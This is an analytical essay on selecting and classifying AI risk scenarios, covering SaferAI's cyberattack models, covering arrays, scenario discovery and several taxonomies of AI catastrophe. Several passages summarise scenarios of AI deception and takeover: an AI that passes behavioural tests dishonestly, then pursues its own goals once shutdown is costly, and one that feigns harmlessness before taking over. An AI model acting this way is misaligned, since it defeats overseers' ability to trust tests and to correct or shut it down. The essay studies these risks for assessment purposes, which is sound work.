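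The researchers then merged sectors that have similar weak points, attract similar attackers and cause similar disruption when they fail. This produced four groups: organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks and hospitals; targets of espionage, such as defence companies and government; infrastructure that depends on industrial control systems, such as power and water; and transport and emergency services. With four groups instead of sixteen sectors, the grid has 140 combinations. The groups include only thirteen of the sixteen sectors on the American list, leaving out dams, food and agriculture, and nuclear sites.

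They combined attackers with targets first and added the type of attack afterwards, which saves work in the same way as a consistency check. Four rules guided the selection. The researchers favoured attacks that have been common in the past, removed unrealistic ones, kept only those in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and dropped near-duplicates. After consulting four cybersecurity experts, they settled on nine:

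| | Attacker level | Target | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Organisations with money or data | Payment fraud by email |
| 2 | 2 | Organisations with money or data | Data theft and extortion |
| 3 | 2 | Organisations with money or data | Theft of login details for resale |
| 4 | 3 | Organisations with money or data | Knocking a service offline |
| 5 | 3 | Small company with money or data | Ransomware |
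| 6 | 3 | Large company with money or data | Ransomware |
| 7 | 4 | Small infrastructure operator | Sabotage |
| 8 | 4 | Large infrastructure operator | Sabotage |
| 9 | 5 | Espionage targets | Theft of secrets |

Scenarios 5 and 6 differ only in the size of the target, as do 7 and 8. The researchers included these pairs to see whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended victims. This partly restored a parameter they had dropped, the strength of the defence. That strength depends on the target, but even targets in the same group, such as a small clinic and a large bank, defend themselves very differently.

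### What the models found

Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The researchers estimated these for attackers with no AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two tests of hacking skill that the models use.

The AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in all but two scenarios, with the largest increase in email fraud by amateurs. The exceptions were espionage and ransomware against large companies, where small decreases in several quantities multiplied into a much larger decrease in the estimated damage. The overall risk was higher with the hypothetical AI than with the AI of October 2025. The best systems of the time solved 55% of the tasks in one test and 12.5% in the other. AI has improved a great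 deal since, so the middle set of estimates is now out of date.

The pairs were inconclusive about larger targets. With better AI, the number of attackers targeting small companies rose, while the number targeting large ones hardly changed. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster for large operators than for small ones, but successful attacks grew more slowly.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model play the part of five experts. On the scenario that both estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger rise in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The other eight estimates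 may therefore be too low. The two declines may also not be real, because the language model tended to give narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowered some averages. SaferAI presents all the figures as illustrative and advises against basing decisions on them without further checks.

### How much of the grid the nine cover

One way to measure coverage is to count pairs of values, such as "a hobbyist" with "a hospital". The original grid has

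5 × 16 + 5 × 7 + 16 × 7 = 227

pairs. A scenario with three parameters contains three pairs, so nine scenarios can contain at most 27 of the 227, or about 12%. Covering them all would take at least 112 scenarios, because each of the sixteen sectors has to appear with each of the seven types of attack.

Using SaferAI's own broader categories is fairer. Five attacker levels, four groups of targets and the seven types of attack in the table make 83 pairs, of which the nine scenarios cover 19. Covering all 83 would take at least 35 scenarios. None of the nine involves transport or emergency services, while six involve organisations with money or data.

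Many of the missing pairs were left out for good reason, since a detailed model of a hobbyist sabotaging a power grid isn't useful if hobbyists can't do it. A bigger problem is that each attacker level appears with only one group of targets. If AI turned out to help the most capable states less than it helps amateurs, we couldn't tell from the nine models whether this was because of the states' skill or their different targets. SaferAI found no clear relationship between an attacker's level and the effect of AI, and suggested differences in targets and types of attack as possible reasons. A tenth scenario in which a level 3 group attacks infrastructure would have helped to separate the effect of skill from the effect of the target.

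Choosing nine combinations by judgment still has an advantage over drawing them at random. In the earlier example of an uneven risk, ten of the 560 sub-scenarios accounted for half the probability. A random draw of nine would miss all ten about 85% of the time, while an expert who knew which attacks are common would probably find several of them.

Recent evidence supports the rule about historical prevalence. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that criminals and state-backed groups still rely mainly on established techniques because these remain effective and profitable. But participants in its study also expected AI to change the mix of techniques, with more impersonation and disinformation aimed at people's trust, which would make past frequency a weaker guide.

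It is also a weak guide to attacks that are rare and very costly. None of the nine scenarios is a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer. In 2017 two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, did damage around the world, and NotPetya crippled the shipping company Maersk, which is in the one target group SaferAI's scenarios leave out. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, asked a small group of experts what would happen if AI that could help attackers build such worms became widely available. The experts' median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

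SaferAI's researchers acknowledged that their selection leaned towards familiar attacks and might miss new ones, such as AI worms. They accepted this bias because they were looking only twelve months ahead, and new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk in that time. That may be true of the number of attacks, but it is harder to defend for the damage they cause, given the estimates for worms.

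### Why SaferAI stopped at nine

The main reasons for choosing only a few scenarios were money and time. Estimating one scenario with human experts took eight weeks and $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's account of the project. At that rate, all 560 combinations would cost $5.6 million and take 86 years if done one after another. Even the 112 needed to cover every pair would cost $1.1 million and take 17 years. Working on many at once would require many more experts, and nine of the 43 the researchers approached agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, with a range and a reason for every estimate.

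Broader scenarios cover more of the risk, but experts find them harder to estimate. "Professional criminals attack a company" describes much of the real risk, yet an expert has to average over companies with very different defences. If the scenario specifies one company with known defences, the expert can answer more confidently, but the answer covers less of the risk. SaferAI chose nine narrower scenarios and accepted that they would not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks.

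Jackson and colleagues describe an approach in which the assessor works systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of acting and the areas of life it could affect, looking for hazards in each and in their interactions, instead of selecting scenarios in advance. This makes the assessor less likely to overlook a hazard just because nobody talks about it. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that the approach can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, so someone still has to choose among them.

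The researchers also limited the detail within each model. Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each question easier to answer and shows where a defence would help most. But experts who estimate small steps separately may each imagine a different way of carrying them out, and multiplying their answers can then give a probability for an attack that none of them had in mind. The researchers therefore kept to broad steps for the most capable states, whose methods are often unknown. They did not estimate AI's effect on any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, since AI could add little. They also did not model one typical computer network in full, because that would need far more estimates and would still represent other networks poorly.

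Some readers thought even this was too detailed. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader named Fabien suggested asking experts directly how much damage a new AI system would cause in a year. He argued that the models treat their quantities as independent, but a profitable attack attracts more attackers, and heavy losses make companies improve their defences. An expert estimating the total damage can allow for both effects. SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier and that broad ones might lead each expert to imagine a different scenario. A single total would also not show where the risk comes from.

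Fabien was not persuaded by the point that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. He wrote that if they agree about every step but disagree about the total, they disagree with the model, and their agreement on the steps only hides this. This seems right. SaferAI replied that some disagreement about totals comes from reading the question differently, but that answers only part of his objection. The two methods, estimating the steps and estimating the total, could check each other, just as an estimate for a whole class can check the sum of its parts. SaferAI would like to try this but has lacked the time and money to hire experts for both.

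The case for using only nine scenarios would weaken if language models could replace most of the experts. In 2025, simulated experts already made it possible to estimate eight scenarios that the project lacked the resources to give to human experts. With better simulated experts, the researchers might manage a few dozen scenarios, about the number needed to cover every pair in their broader categories. Someone would still have to write each scenario, collect figures on past attacks and check the answers.

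### Bounding cases

Another way to represent many scenarios is to study only the worst one. If a defence works against the worst case, it should work against everything milder, so one study can cover hundreds of scenarios without estimating their probabilities.

Using the worst scenario to stand for the rest requires one that is at least as bad as every other in every way that matters, and there may be no such scenario. The largest pipe break in a reactor drains water fastest, but pressure also drops quickly, which lets low-pressure pumps add water. After a small break, the pressure can stay too high for those pumps. A reactor that could survive the largest break might therefore melt down after a small one if its high-pressure pumps failed.

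Before the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, American nuclear safety relied on a bounding argument. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this held that even the worst accident would have almost no consequences, because physical barriers would contain the radioactivity. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was improbable, which required estimates for many accidents. Rasmussen's team, which produced the 1975 study, found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island developed from such minor events.

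A bounding case also gives very little information about the size of the risk. In the imaginary plant, breaks of all sizes together happen about 0.011 times a year, and the worst accident costs $20 billion. Treating every break as the worst one gives an average loss of $222 million a year, about 3,000 times the actual figure of $75,000. This overestimate hardly matters if the plant can withstand the worst case cheaply, but otherwise the owner can't tell whether the money would be better spent on smaller breaks.

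Analysts of AI risk sometimes study an extreme case for a different purpose, to find out whether a catastrophe is possible. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Threat Modeling* page lists a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, around 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Showing that such an attack is impossible would not rule out smaller blackouts. A bounding argument supports conclusions about milder cases only by showing that a system can survive the worst one.

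### Diverse sets

Where no scenario is worst in every respect, an analyst can pick scenarios that differ from each other as much as possible. A simple procedure is to start with one scenario and repeatedly add the one least like any already chosen. This requires a measure of difference, such as the number of parameters whose values differ between two scenarios.

On SaferAI's grid, at most five scenarios can differ on all three parameters, because there are only five levels of attacker. Nine scenarios can still avoid repeating any combination of two values. SaferAI's nine repeat several, and SaferAI did this deliberately in the two matched pairs of scenarios. Comparing two scenarios that differ only in size can show the effect of size, which comparing two very different scenarios can't. A set chosen purely for diversity would show how widely the results vary but give little idea of why.

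The researchers did use a diversity rule elsewhere in the project, to choose which tasks from a hacking test to show the experts. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked tasks at even intervals. If a task overlapped too much with the others, they swapped it for a neighbour in the ranking that required different skills. Neighbouring tasks are about equally hard, so a swap changed the skills covered without much affecting the spread of difficulty.

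Scenarios rarely have such an order, and the measure of difference can be arbitrary. If it counts the parameters on which two scenarios differ, a hobbyist is as different from a slightly better hobbyist as from a national intelligence agency. Splitting one parameter into two also doubles its weight. Because the procedure selects for diversity without accounting for probability, it tends to pick strange combinations from the edges of the grid. An analyst should therefore screen out impossible combinations first and, if possible, record how much of the total probability each chosen scenario represents.

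### Covering every pair

Software testers have a more systematic way to cover a large grid with a small set of cases. A program may fail only under a particular combination of settings, and there are usually far too many combinations to test them all. Testers instead use a pairwise covering array, a set of combinations in which every pair of values for any two settings appears at least once.

In the earlier grid of pandemics, fifteen of the 90 combinations are enough to include all 61 pairs. Fifteen is the minimum because each of the five routes of transmission has to appear with each of the three fatality ratios. The reduction is much larger when there are many parameters, because each combination then covers many pairs at once. Twenty parameters with five values each have more than 95 trillion combinations, but according to *Combinatorial Testing*, as few as 45 of them can cover every pair.

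Software testers can justify testing a few scenarios in place of hundreds with evidence about how programs fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied software failures between 1999 and 2004. Most involved only one or two parameters, and progressively fewer involved three or more, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. For one web server, Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that single values caused about 40% of the failures and pairs of values caused another 30%. Almost 90% involved three or fewer parameters.

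Testing every pair is therefore guaranteed to trigger only about 70% of that server's failures. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six parameters, and in several studies, tests of every combination of four to six values found all the faults that exhaustive testing did. Covering larger combinations requires more scenarios. For the pandemics, covering every triple of values takes at least 45 scenarios, half the grid. SaferAI's grid has only three parameters, so covering every triple means studying all 560 combinations.

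The evidence from software may not carry over to catastrophes. Engineers build dangerous systems to withstand one or two failures, so the disasters that do happen are likely to need several at once. Three conditions contributed to the Fukushima disaster: a great earthquake, a tsunami higher than the planned maximum, and emergency power equipment in places that could flood. A set of scenarios that covered each pair of these conditions could still have missed the combination of all three.

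A software test also takes little effort to run and shows immediately whether the program failed, whereas experts may need weeks to produce an estimate for a risk scenario, and the estimate can be wrong. Pair coverage is probably more useful to risk analysts for checking a set of scenarios than for choosing one. Counting the missing pairs takes a few minutes, and each missing pair prompts analysts to explain why they left it out. For SaferAI's nine, the count would have immediately drawn attention to transport and emergency services.

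### Scenario discovery

All these methods require the analyst to choose scenarios before knowing how they turn out. *Scenario discovery* (2025), a set of lecture slides, notes that people often see scenarios chosen this way as arbitrary or biased, and that it is hard to pick a few in advance that will matter for policy. In scenario discovery, the analyst runs a computer model first and picks the scenarios from the results. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) defines a scenario in this method as a set of future conditions in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals.

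Suppose a health department wants to know when its contact tracing would fail to contain an outbreak. It simulates 10,000 outbreaks, varying how contagious the disease is, how often it spreads before symptoms appear and how quickly tracers reach people. Tracing fails in 1,000 of them. An algorithm then searches for a simple description of the failures.

The usual algorithm is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains all 10,000 runs and trims a thin slice from one end of one parameter's range, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs. It repeats this many times. The final box might be "at least 30% of spread happens before symptoms, and tracing takes more than three days". If 900 of its 1,200 runs are failures, its density is 75%, and its coverage is 90% because there are 1,000 failures in total. The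 box is the scenario, and planners can read it as a warning about slow tracing.

Further trimming usually raises the density but leaves out more of the failures. The analyst can add boxes to cover the rest, but this makes the list longer. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) compares PRIM with another algorithm, CART, which divides the space into regions that don't overlap. CART often scores better on both coverage and density, but it can need so many regions that nobody can make sense of them. For this reason, studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy.

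The method needs many runs of a model that can calculate an outcome for any combination. According to Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, PRIM may do poorly when there are many inputs and each run takes a lot of computing time. He therefore trains a faster statistical model on a limited number of runs, uses it to predict the outcomes of many more, and gives those predictions to PRIM. In his experiments, this cut the runs needed by 75% on average.

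Even thousands of runs can miss a small region where a plan fails. If that region is one ten-thousandth of the space, 10,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing it. The share of runs that fail estimates the probability of failure only if the analyst has drawn the combinations in proportion to how likely they are. Above all, the computer searches only the ranges the analyst gives it. If TEPCO had simulated thousands of tsunamis at Fukushima Daiichi but none higher than its planned maximum of 5.7 metres, it would not have found the flooding of the reactor buildings.

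For most AI catastrophes, nobody has a model that can calculate the outcome of an arbitrary combination. SaferAI's models can't do this for the 560 combinations, because each new attacker, target or type of attack needs new estimates from experts. But an analyst could use scenario discovery within one of the nine that SaferAI modeled. The experts gave ranges for the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage, and SaferAI already draws thousands of samples from those ranges. PRIM could search the samples for the conditions under which yearly damage passes, say, $1 billion. Those conditions might be a rise in the number of attackers together with a modest rise in their success rate, and defenders could then watch for both.

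## How exhaustive and illustrative taxonomies divide up catastrophe

Covering arrays, scenario discovery and the other ways of choosing scenarios all work within an existing grid or model, so they can't find a catastrophe outside it. Some researchers have tried to classify every possible catastrophe, while others have settled for describing a few important kinds in detail.

### Coverage by yes-or-no questions

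The simplest way to cover every case is to ask a yes-or-no question. Every catastrophe either involves nuclear weapons or doesn't, so those two categories include even catastrophes that nobody has imagined. The analyst can keep splitting categories with further questions, and the final categories will still cover everything as long as each split covers all the cases in the category it divides. Some of Chin's seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, work the same way.

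Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built a taxonomy of this kind for AI. They start from the assumption that AI has harmed a whole society and ask up to five questions about the people who created it. The first "no" ends the questioning:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
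| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponization |

Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, but stopping at the first "no" reduces them to six types. Five "yes" answers lead to Type 6, state weaponization. Every harm falls into exactly one type, so the six types form a partition.

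The taxonomy includes Type 1 because its other questions, about what the creators expected or wanted, have no clear answer if nobody in particular is responsible. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were later able to reverse the damage.

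In their much worse fictional example, companies automate their management and then most other jobs, and the automated ones prefer to trade with each other because it is faster. Eventually the mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies form a "production web" and can supply one another without human input. Without any of them planning the outcome, they keep producing as the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need run out. By then people depend on them too much to shut them down easily.

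The best argument for an exhaustive taxonomy is that it can lead people to a risk like this. Most earlier research on large-scale AI risks had focused on a single system with the wrong goals. An analyst who works through the six types has to put something under "diffusion of responsibility", or at least notice that it is empty, whereas a list of examples doesn't show which kinds of catastrophe are missing.

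### What the guarantee is worth

Critch and Russell admit that an exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful. For example, sorting catastrophes by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover them all but wouldn't be informative. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it helps people find new risks or ways to reduce them.

Even someone who knows a disaster's type can predict little about what would happen. Type 1 includes both the flash crash and the production web, so a Type 1 disaster could be a brief stock market crash or human extinction. The type could have a probability, but no single damage figure would represent it well.

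British pandemic planning had a similar weakness. Covid-19 fell under the list's category of emerging diseases, but officials had planned only for the scenario they had put in that category, a small outbreak like SARS.

Real cases can also be harder to classify than they look. If a criminal releases an AI-guided computer worm to cripple one rival company and it disables hospitals around the world, the case belongs in Type 2, "bigger than expected", because the question about expected impact comes before the one about intent. Someone looking for crimes wouldn't look in that category.

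The questions are also about creators, not users. Under Type 5, Critch and Russell mention delivery-drone software that someone could repurpose for carrying explosives. Its developers meant no harm, so strictly it belongs under an earlier type, unless the criminal who altered it counts as its creator. Although each question logically has an answer, two careful analysts could easily disagree about this case, or about whether an expected impact was "major" or a risk "substantial".

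The order of the questions can also distort estimates. An expert who had no idea and answered each question fifty-fifty would give Type 1 a probability of 50% and Type 6 about 3%. If the first question were whether a state had intended the harm, the same expert would give state weaponization 50%. Experts should therefore compare the types directly with one another before trusting the numbers.

### Yampolskiy's grid of causes

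An earlier attempt, Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorts dangerous AI systems by when and how they became dangerous. Two stages and four causes give eight pathways. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives examples of each, including these:

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | An insider sabotages the software | A hacker reverses the goal of a system meant to cure cancer |
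| By mistake | The designers give it goals that conflict with human values | It misunderstands a spoken command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the bit that keeps it friendly |
| Independently | It improves itself and develops its own goals | It pretends to be harmless for years, then takes over |

*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes the grid as an attempt to cover every path to a dangerous system, however unlikely the path or mild the damage. This is why the grid includes the cosmic ray, which Yampolskiy calls highly unlikely but still worth considering. It is also why the cosmic ray gets as much space as deliberate design, which he considers the most important problem in AI safety.

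The boxes also overlap. Yampolskiy acknowledges that a system can acquire dangerous properties at both stages and that most of the problems he lists would fit several boxes, so he put each where he thought it most likely to occur. Deliberate design overlaps with nearly everything, because a malicious designer can build in any of the other faults.

Critch and Russell say the grid is not exhaustive, because it presumes that a system's creators share one intention. The objection is fair for something like the flash crash, in which many separately designed systems did the damage together. Yampolskiy notes that a group of AIs can be dangerous even if each is safe, and puts this under "independently, after deployment". But he defines that cause as a system modifying itself, which none of the trading algorithms had to do. His grid covers how a single system becomes dangerous, and a catastrophe can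 happen without any single system being dangerous.

A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later tried the grid on a large collection of risks from other people's taxonomies. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, describe how they had to rebuild it. Their coders found "cause" too broad, since it mixed up who acted with whether they meant to. They also found that they were using "environment" only to say that nobody had acted. After three rounds of changes, the team had three questions with three possible answers each:

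- Who or what causes the risk: a human, an AI, or other?
- Is it intentional, unintentional, or other?
- Does it arise before deployment, after deployment, or other?

The "other" category makes the new version exhaustive, but it holds about a fifth of the risks for the first question, 30% for the second and a quarter for the third. Some of those entries describe an interaction between people and AI, and others are too vague to classify. For risks in which people gradually lose control over their own decisions, half the entries have "other" as the cause. Blame is hardest to assign in slow catastrophes like these, so a taxonomy based on who acted is least informative about them.

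### Illustrative taxonomies

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, made no attempt to cover every case. The three researchers, from the Center for AI Safety, chose four sources of risk that they thought called for intervention:

- malicious use, in which people use AI to cause harm on purpose;
- an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems;
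- organizational risks, meaning accidents at the organisations that build and use AI;
- rogue AIs, which people can no longer control.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the causes as intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal. These headings are almost the same as Yampolskiy's, but they cover quite different things. Yampolskiy's "environment" includes cosmic rays and messages from space, while theirs refers to competitive pressure.

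Most of the value is in the detail under each heading. On bioterrorism, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues begin with people who want to cause mass death, such as the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 13 people in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, so it would be ten times higher if AI assistants gave ten times as many people the skills. They therefore recommend restricting access to the most dangerous models, improving biosecurity and making developers legally liable.

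A reader can dispute each step of this argument, which isn't possible with a category labelled "on purpose, after deployment". For example, the proportionality seems doubtful because it assumes that the newly skilled people would be as likely to attack as the existing experts, and they could be more or less likely.

Their story about a rogue AI is similarly specific. A company tests a new system for bad behaviour and retrains it until it passes. The system has learned to pass the tests without acquiring the goals the company wanted. It behaves well until so many people rely on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, then begins to pursue its own goals. In Critch and Russell's tree, this is probably just "worse than expected". The story is more useful to a developer because it illustrates why passing behavioural tests may not be good evidence of safety.

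Hendrycks and colleagues note that some of the catastrophes they outline are incompatible. For example, their list includes both human extinction and a permanent dictatorship over humans, and at most one can happen. A list of risks can include incompatible outcomes, although predicting both would be a defect in a forecast. Kaplan and Garrick's set of triplets requires that no two categories apply to the same event.

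The overlaps cause more trouble, because the same catastrophe can be counted more than once. A company might rush a system out to beat a competitor, ignore its own safety staff, and then lose control of what it released. That catastrophe belongs under three of the four headings. If each heading had a probability of 5%, and this scenario made up half of that under each of its three headings, adding up the four would count its 2.5% three times. Adding up an illustrative list can therefore overstate the total risk even though the list leaves things out.

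The Cambridge taxonomy by Coburn and colleagues is broader but shallower. Its 55 scenarios, one for each type of threat, are stress tests for companies. Because they all have the same annual probability, a company can easily see which would hurt it most. The list is less suited to catastrophes because one scenario gives only one point on a threat's damage curve. A company that could survive a 1-in-100-year pandemic might not survive a 1-in-1,000-year one.

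A strong argument for illustrative taxonomies is that people need examples to do almost anything with a risk, even when an exhaustive tree shows them where to look. SaferAI's experts could estimate ransomware attacks on a small company, but they would have struggled to estimate "criminal weaponization". Critch and Russell evidently felt the same need, since they wrote seven stories to explain four of their types. They left out stories for criminal weaponization because it is easy to imagine.

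### Classifying the parts of a catastrophe

A third approach is to classify the parts of catastrophes and let analysts combine them. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a global catastrophe into three parts: a critical system that fails, a way for the failure to spread around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit it. The critical systems include the climate, human cells, food supply and electricity.

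An asteroid strike shows how the parts fit together. People lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, the impact throws up dust that spreads through the atmosphere, and the dust blocks sunlight long enough for the food system to fail. A supervolcano or a nuclear war could also fill the sky with dust or soot. A list sorted by cause would separate these three scenarios because their causes have little in common, even though the food system fails in much the same way in each.

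Of the eight catastrophes that Avin and his co-authors classify, asteroid deflection helps with only one, while producing food without sunlight would help with three. They caution that a measure's priority also depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk. Still, a planner who considered each catastrophe separately could easily undervalue this kind of food production.

Avin and colleagues also want to use the scheme to find unstudied risks by looking at unusual combinations of systems and ways of spreading. But the possible combinations multiply, as they do with any parameters, and there are even more of them because a real catastrophe can involve several systems and several ways of spreading.

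They ran into this problem themselves, because their main table combines critical systems with ways of spreading but leaves out failures of prevention, which would split every scenario much more finely. For example, the table has a single entry for "natural pandemic", but a pandemic that officials missed because they had underfunded animal health monitoring needs a different remedy from one that escaped from a laboratory. The laboratory case can be split again by whether a technician, the laboratory's managers or an international body failed. They expect future collaborations to add this dimension, and say that even exploring every combination would not rule out "black swans".

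Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply a similar idea to a single AI system. Their method is the aspect-by-aspect search for hazards that Jackson and colleagues describe. It starts from what the system can do rather than from what could break, as Avin and colleagues do, so it suits a developer who has a new model and no history of accidents. Both schemes are systematic, and SaferAI's warning about an overwhelming number of scenarios applies to both.

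*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides catastrophe into stages instead. Its starting points are misaligned autonomous systems, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment, which are close to the four sources in Hendrycks and colleagues. It then traces how the harm could spread, why people might fail to stop it, and why they might fail to recover. The possible endpoints are human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

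Each step needs its own evidence. Someone who argues that AI could start a regional war, for example, still has to show that the war would spread everywhere, and then that it would kill everyone, which is harder to show because people live in many places and some could adapt. A single category labelled "existential risk from misuse" makes these steps easy to skip. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities. Their endpoints can overlap, so anyone who assigned probabilities to them would have to avoid counting the same future twice.

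### One attack in each scheme

Suppose a small extremist group gets help from a widely available AI model and starts a pandemic that kills millions of people. The company that made the model had rushed its release to beat a competitor and skipped some safety tests. The schemes would classify the attack roughly like this:

| Scheme | Where the attack belongs | What an analyst would examine next |
|---|---|---|
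| Critch and Russell | "Worse than expected" or "wilful indifference" | What the company knew about the risk before release |
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, after deployment | How people can turn a deployed system to harmful uses |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, made worse by an AI race and organisational failures | Access to the model, biosecurity and the company's liability |
| Coburn and colleagues | Pandemic | How an organisation would cope |
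| Avin and colleagues | Human health; infection and travel; failures of prevention | Measures that would also work against natural pandemics |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Biological knowledge and skills; harm to health | Which of the model's abilities to test |

Critch and Russell's classification of the attack may be surprising. The extremists are criminals, but they did not create the model, so the taxonomy's questions lead to the company. That is a reasonable way to identify who could have prevented the attack at the source, but it is little help to police looking for the extremists. The Cambridge taxonomy does not consider the AI's role, which is fine for a business checking whether it could function with half its staff ill.

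The AI race is also easy to overlook in Yampolskiy's grid. A rushed release and a careful one can fall in the same cell, because in both cases the attackers act on purpose after deployment. An analyst who used only that grid might recommend better defences against misuse and never consider why the company had skipped its tests.

An attack by extremists fits easily into the illustrative lists because it is a familiar idea. The lists do less well with a larger version of the flash crash, in which thousands of ordinary AI systems interact and cause a lasting collapse of trade. Hendrycks and colleagues' closest heading is probably the AI race, but it doesn't fit well if every company tested its own system properly and would have accepted a slower pace. Critch and Russell's tree immediately places the collapse in Type 1, because nobody is primarily accountable.

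### What MIT found by merging 74 documents

The MIT database lets readers compare many taxonomies at once. Its first version, in August 2024, had about 770 categories of risk from 43 documents. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced version 4, which added nine documents, including Chin's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists version 4 as its latest update, and the March 2026 version of the accompanying paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

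The team sorted these risks into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm, and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The median document covered 8 of the 24, and the broadest covered 20. Two documents, or 3%, included the welfare and rights of AI systems, and 7% included risks from interactions between AI systems.

The taxonomies that aim to be exhaustive did not cover more subdomains. Slattery and colleagues credit both Critch and Russell's taxonomy and Yampolskiy's with 4, compared with 6 for Hendrycks and colleagues. Slattery and colleagues counted the risks that each paper described, so a guarantee of coverage did not raise a paper's count. The low count doesn't refute the logic of Critch and Russell's tree, which would have a place for a leak of medical records that harmed a whole society. But Critch and Russell never discuss such a leak, so their paper would leave a reader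 no better prepared for one.

The 7% may be too low, however. Critch and Russell emphasise the interaction of many AI systems more than almost anything else, yet the MIT team's table doesn't mark their paper as covering multi-agent risks. The five documents it does mark all appear late in the list, which suggests that the team added the subdomain after coding the older documents. Researchers have probably neglected these risks, but by less than the figure suggests.

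The number 1,725 also overstates how many different risks there are. The team counted broad categories and their subcategories separately, so "privacy risks" and "leaking sensitive information" can both be entries from one document. Three of the 74 documents are related taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues (2021, 2022 and 2023) of risks from language models and similar systems. They cover many of the same subdomains, so a risk that appears in all three has not been independently confirmed three times.

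Matching lists of risks by name can mislead an analyst. One document uses "privacy" to mean protection against a model that leaks its training data, and another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance, so the two lists seem to agree when they don't. Other documents use different names for the same risk, so a list can seem to omit a risk that it covers.

Even after the merging, some risks fit more than one subdomain. AI-generated disinformation, for example, is both misinformation and misuse. The team put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, usually on one coder's judgment, and has not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. It also did not record how likely or severe the risks are. The database is a good place to check whether a list has overlooked a subject, but the number of entries on a subject does not measure how dangerous it is.

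Merging lists can't reveal a risk that is missing from all of them. The team started with one of Weidinger's taxonomies and added to it whenever the collected risks didn't fit, ending up with 24 subdomains. This is a sensible way to organise risks that people have written about, but it doesn't reserve a category for any others.

### Using more than one taxonomy

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies*, advise AI developers not to rely on a single taxonomy. The examples above support this. Critch and Russell's "bigger than expected" type includes a story about a free advice chatbot that works well in tests with individuals. It becomes so popular that whole groups of friends receive the same advice to get away from their sources of stress, and many leave their jobs or courses together. Someone who had read only Hendrycks and colleagues could miss this scenario, because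 it involves no malice and no AI escaping control, and it need not involve a race. It might count as an organisational accident, but few people would think of it from that heading.

The check also works in the other direction. A reader of Critch and Russell could place the story of the AI that passes its tests dishonestly under "worse than expected" and see that the tree doesn't show how such a failure would happen. In an afternoon, an analyst could write at least one concrete scenario for each of the six types and mark any type for which nobody can think of one. Sorting the scenarios by Avin and colleagues' parts would then show which ones share a defence.

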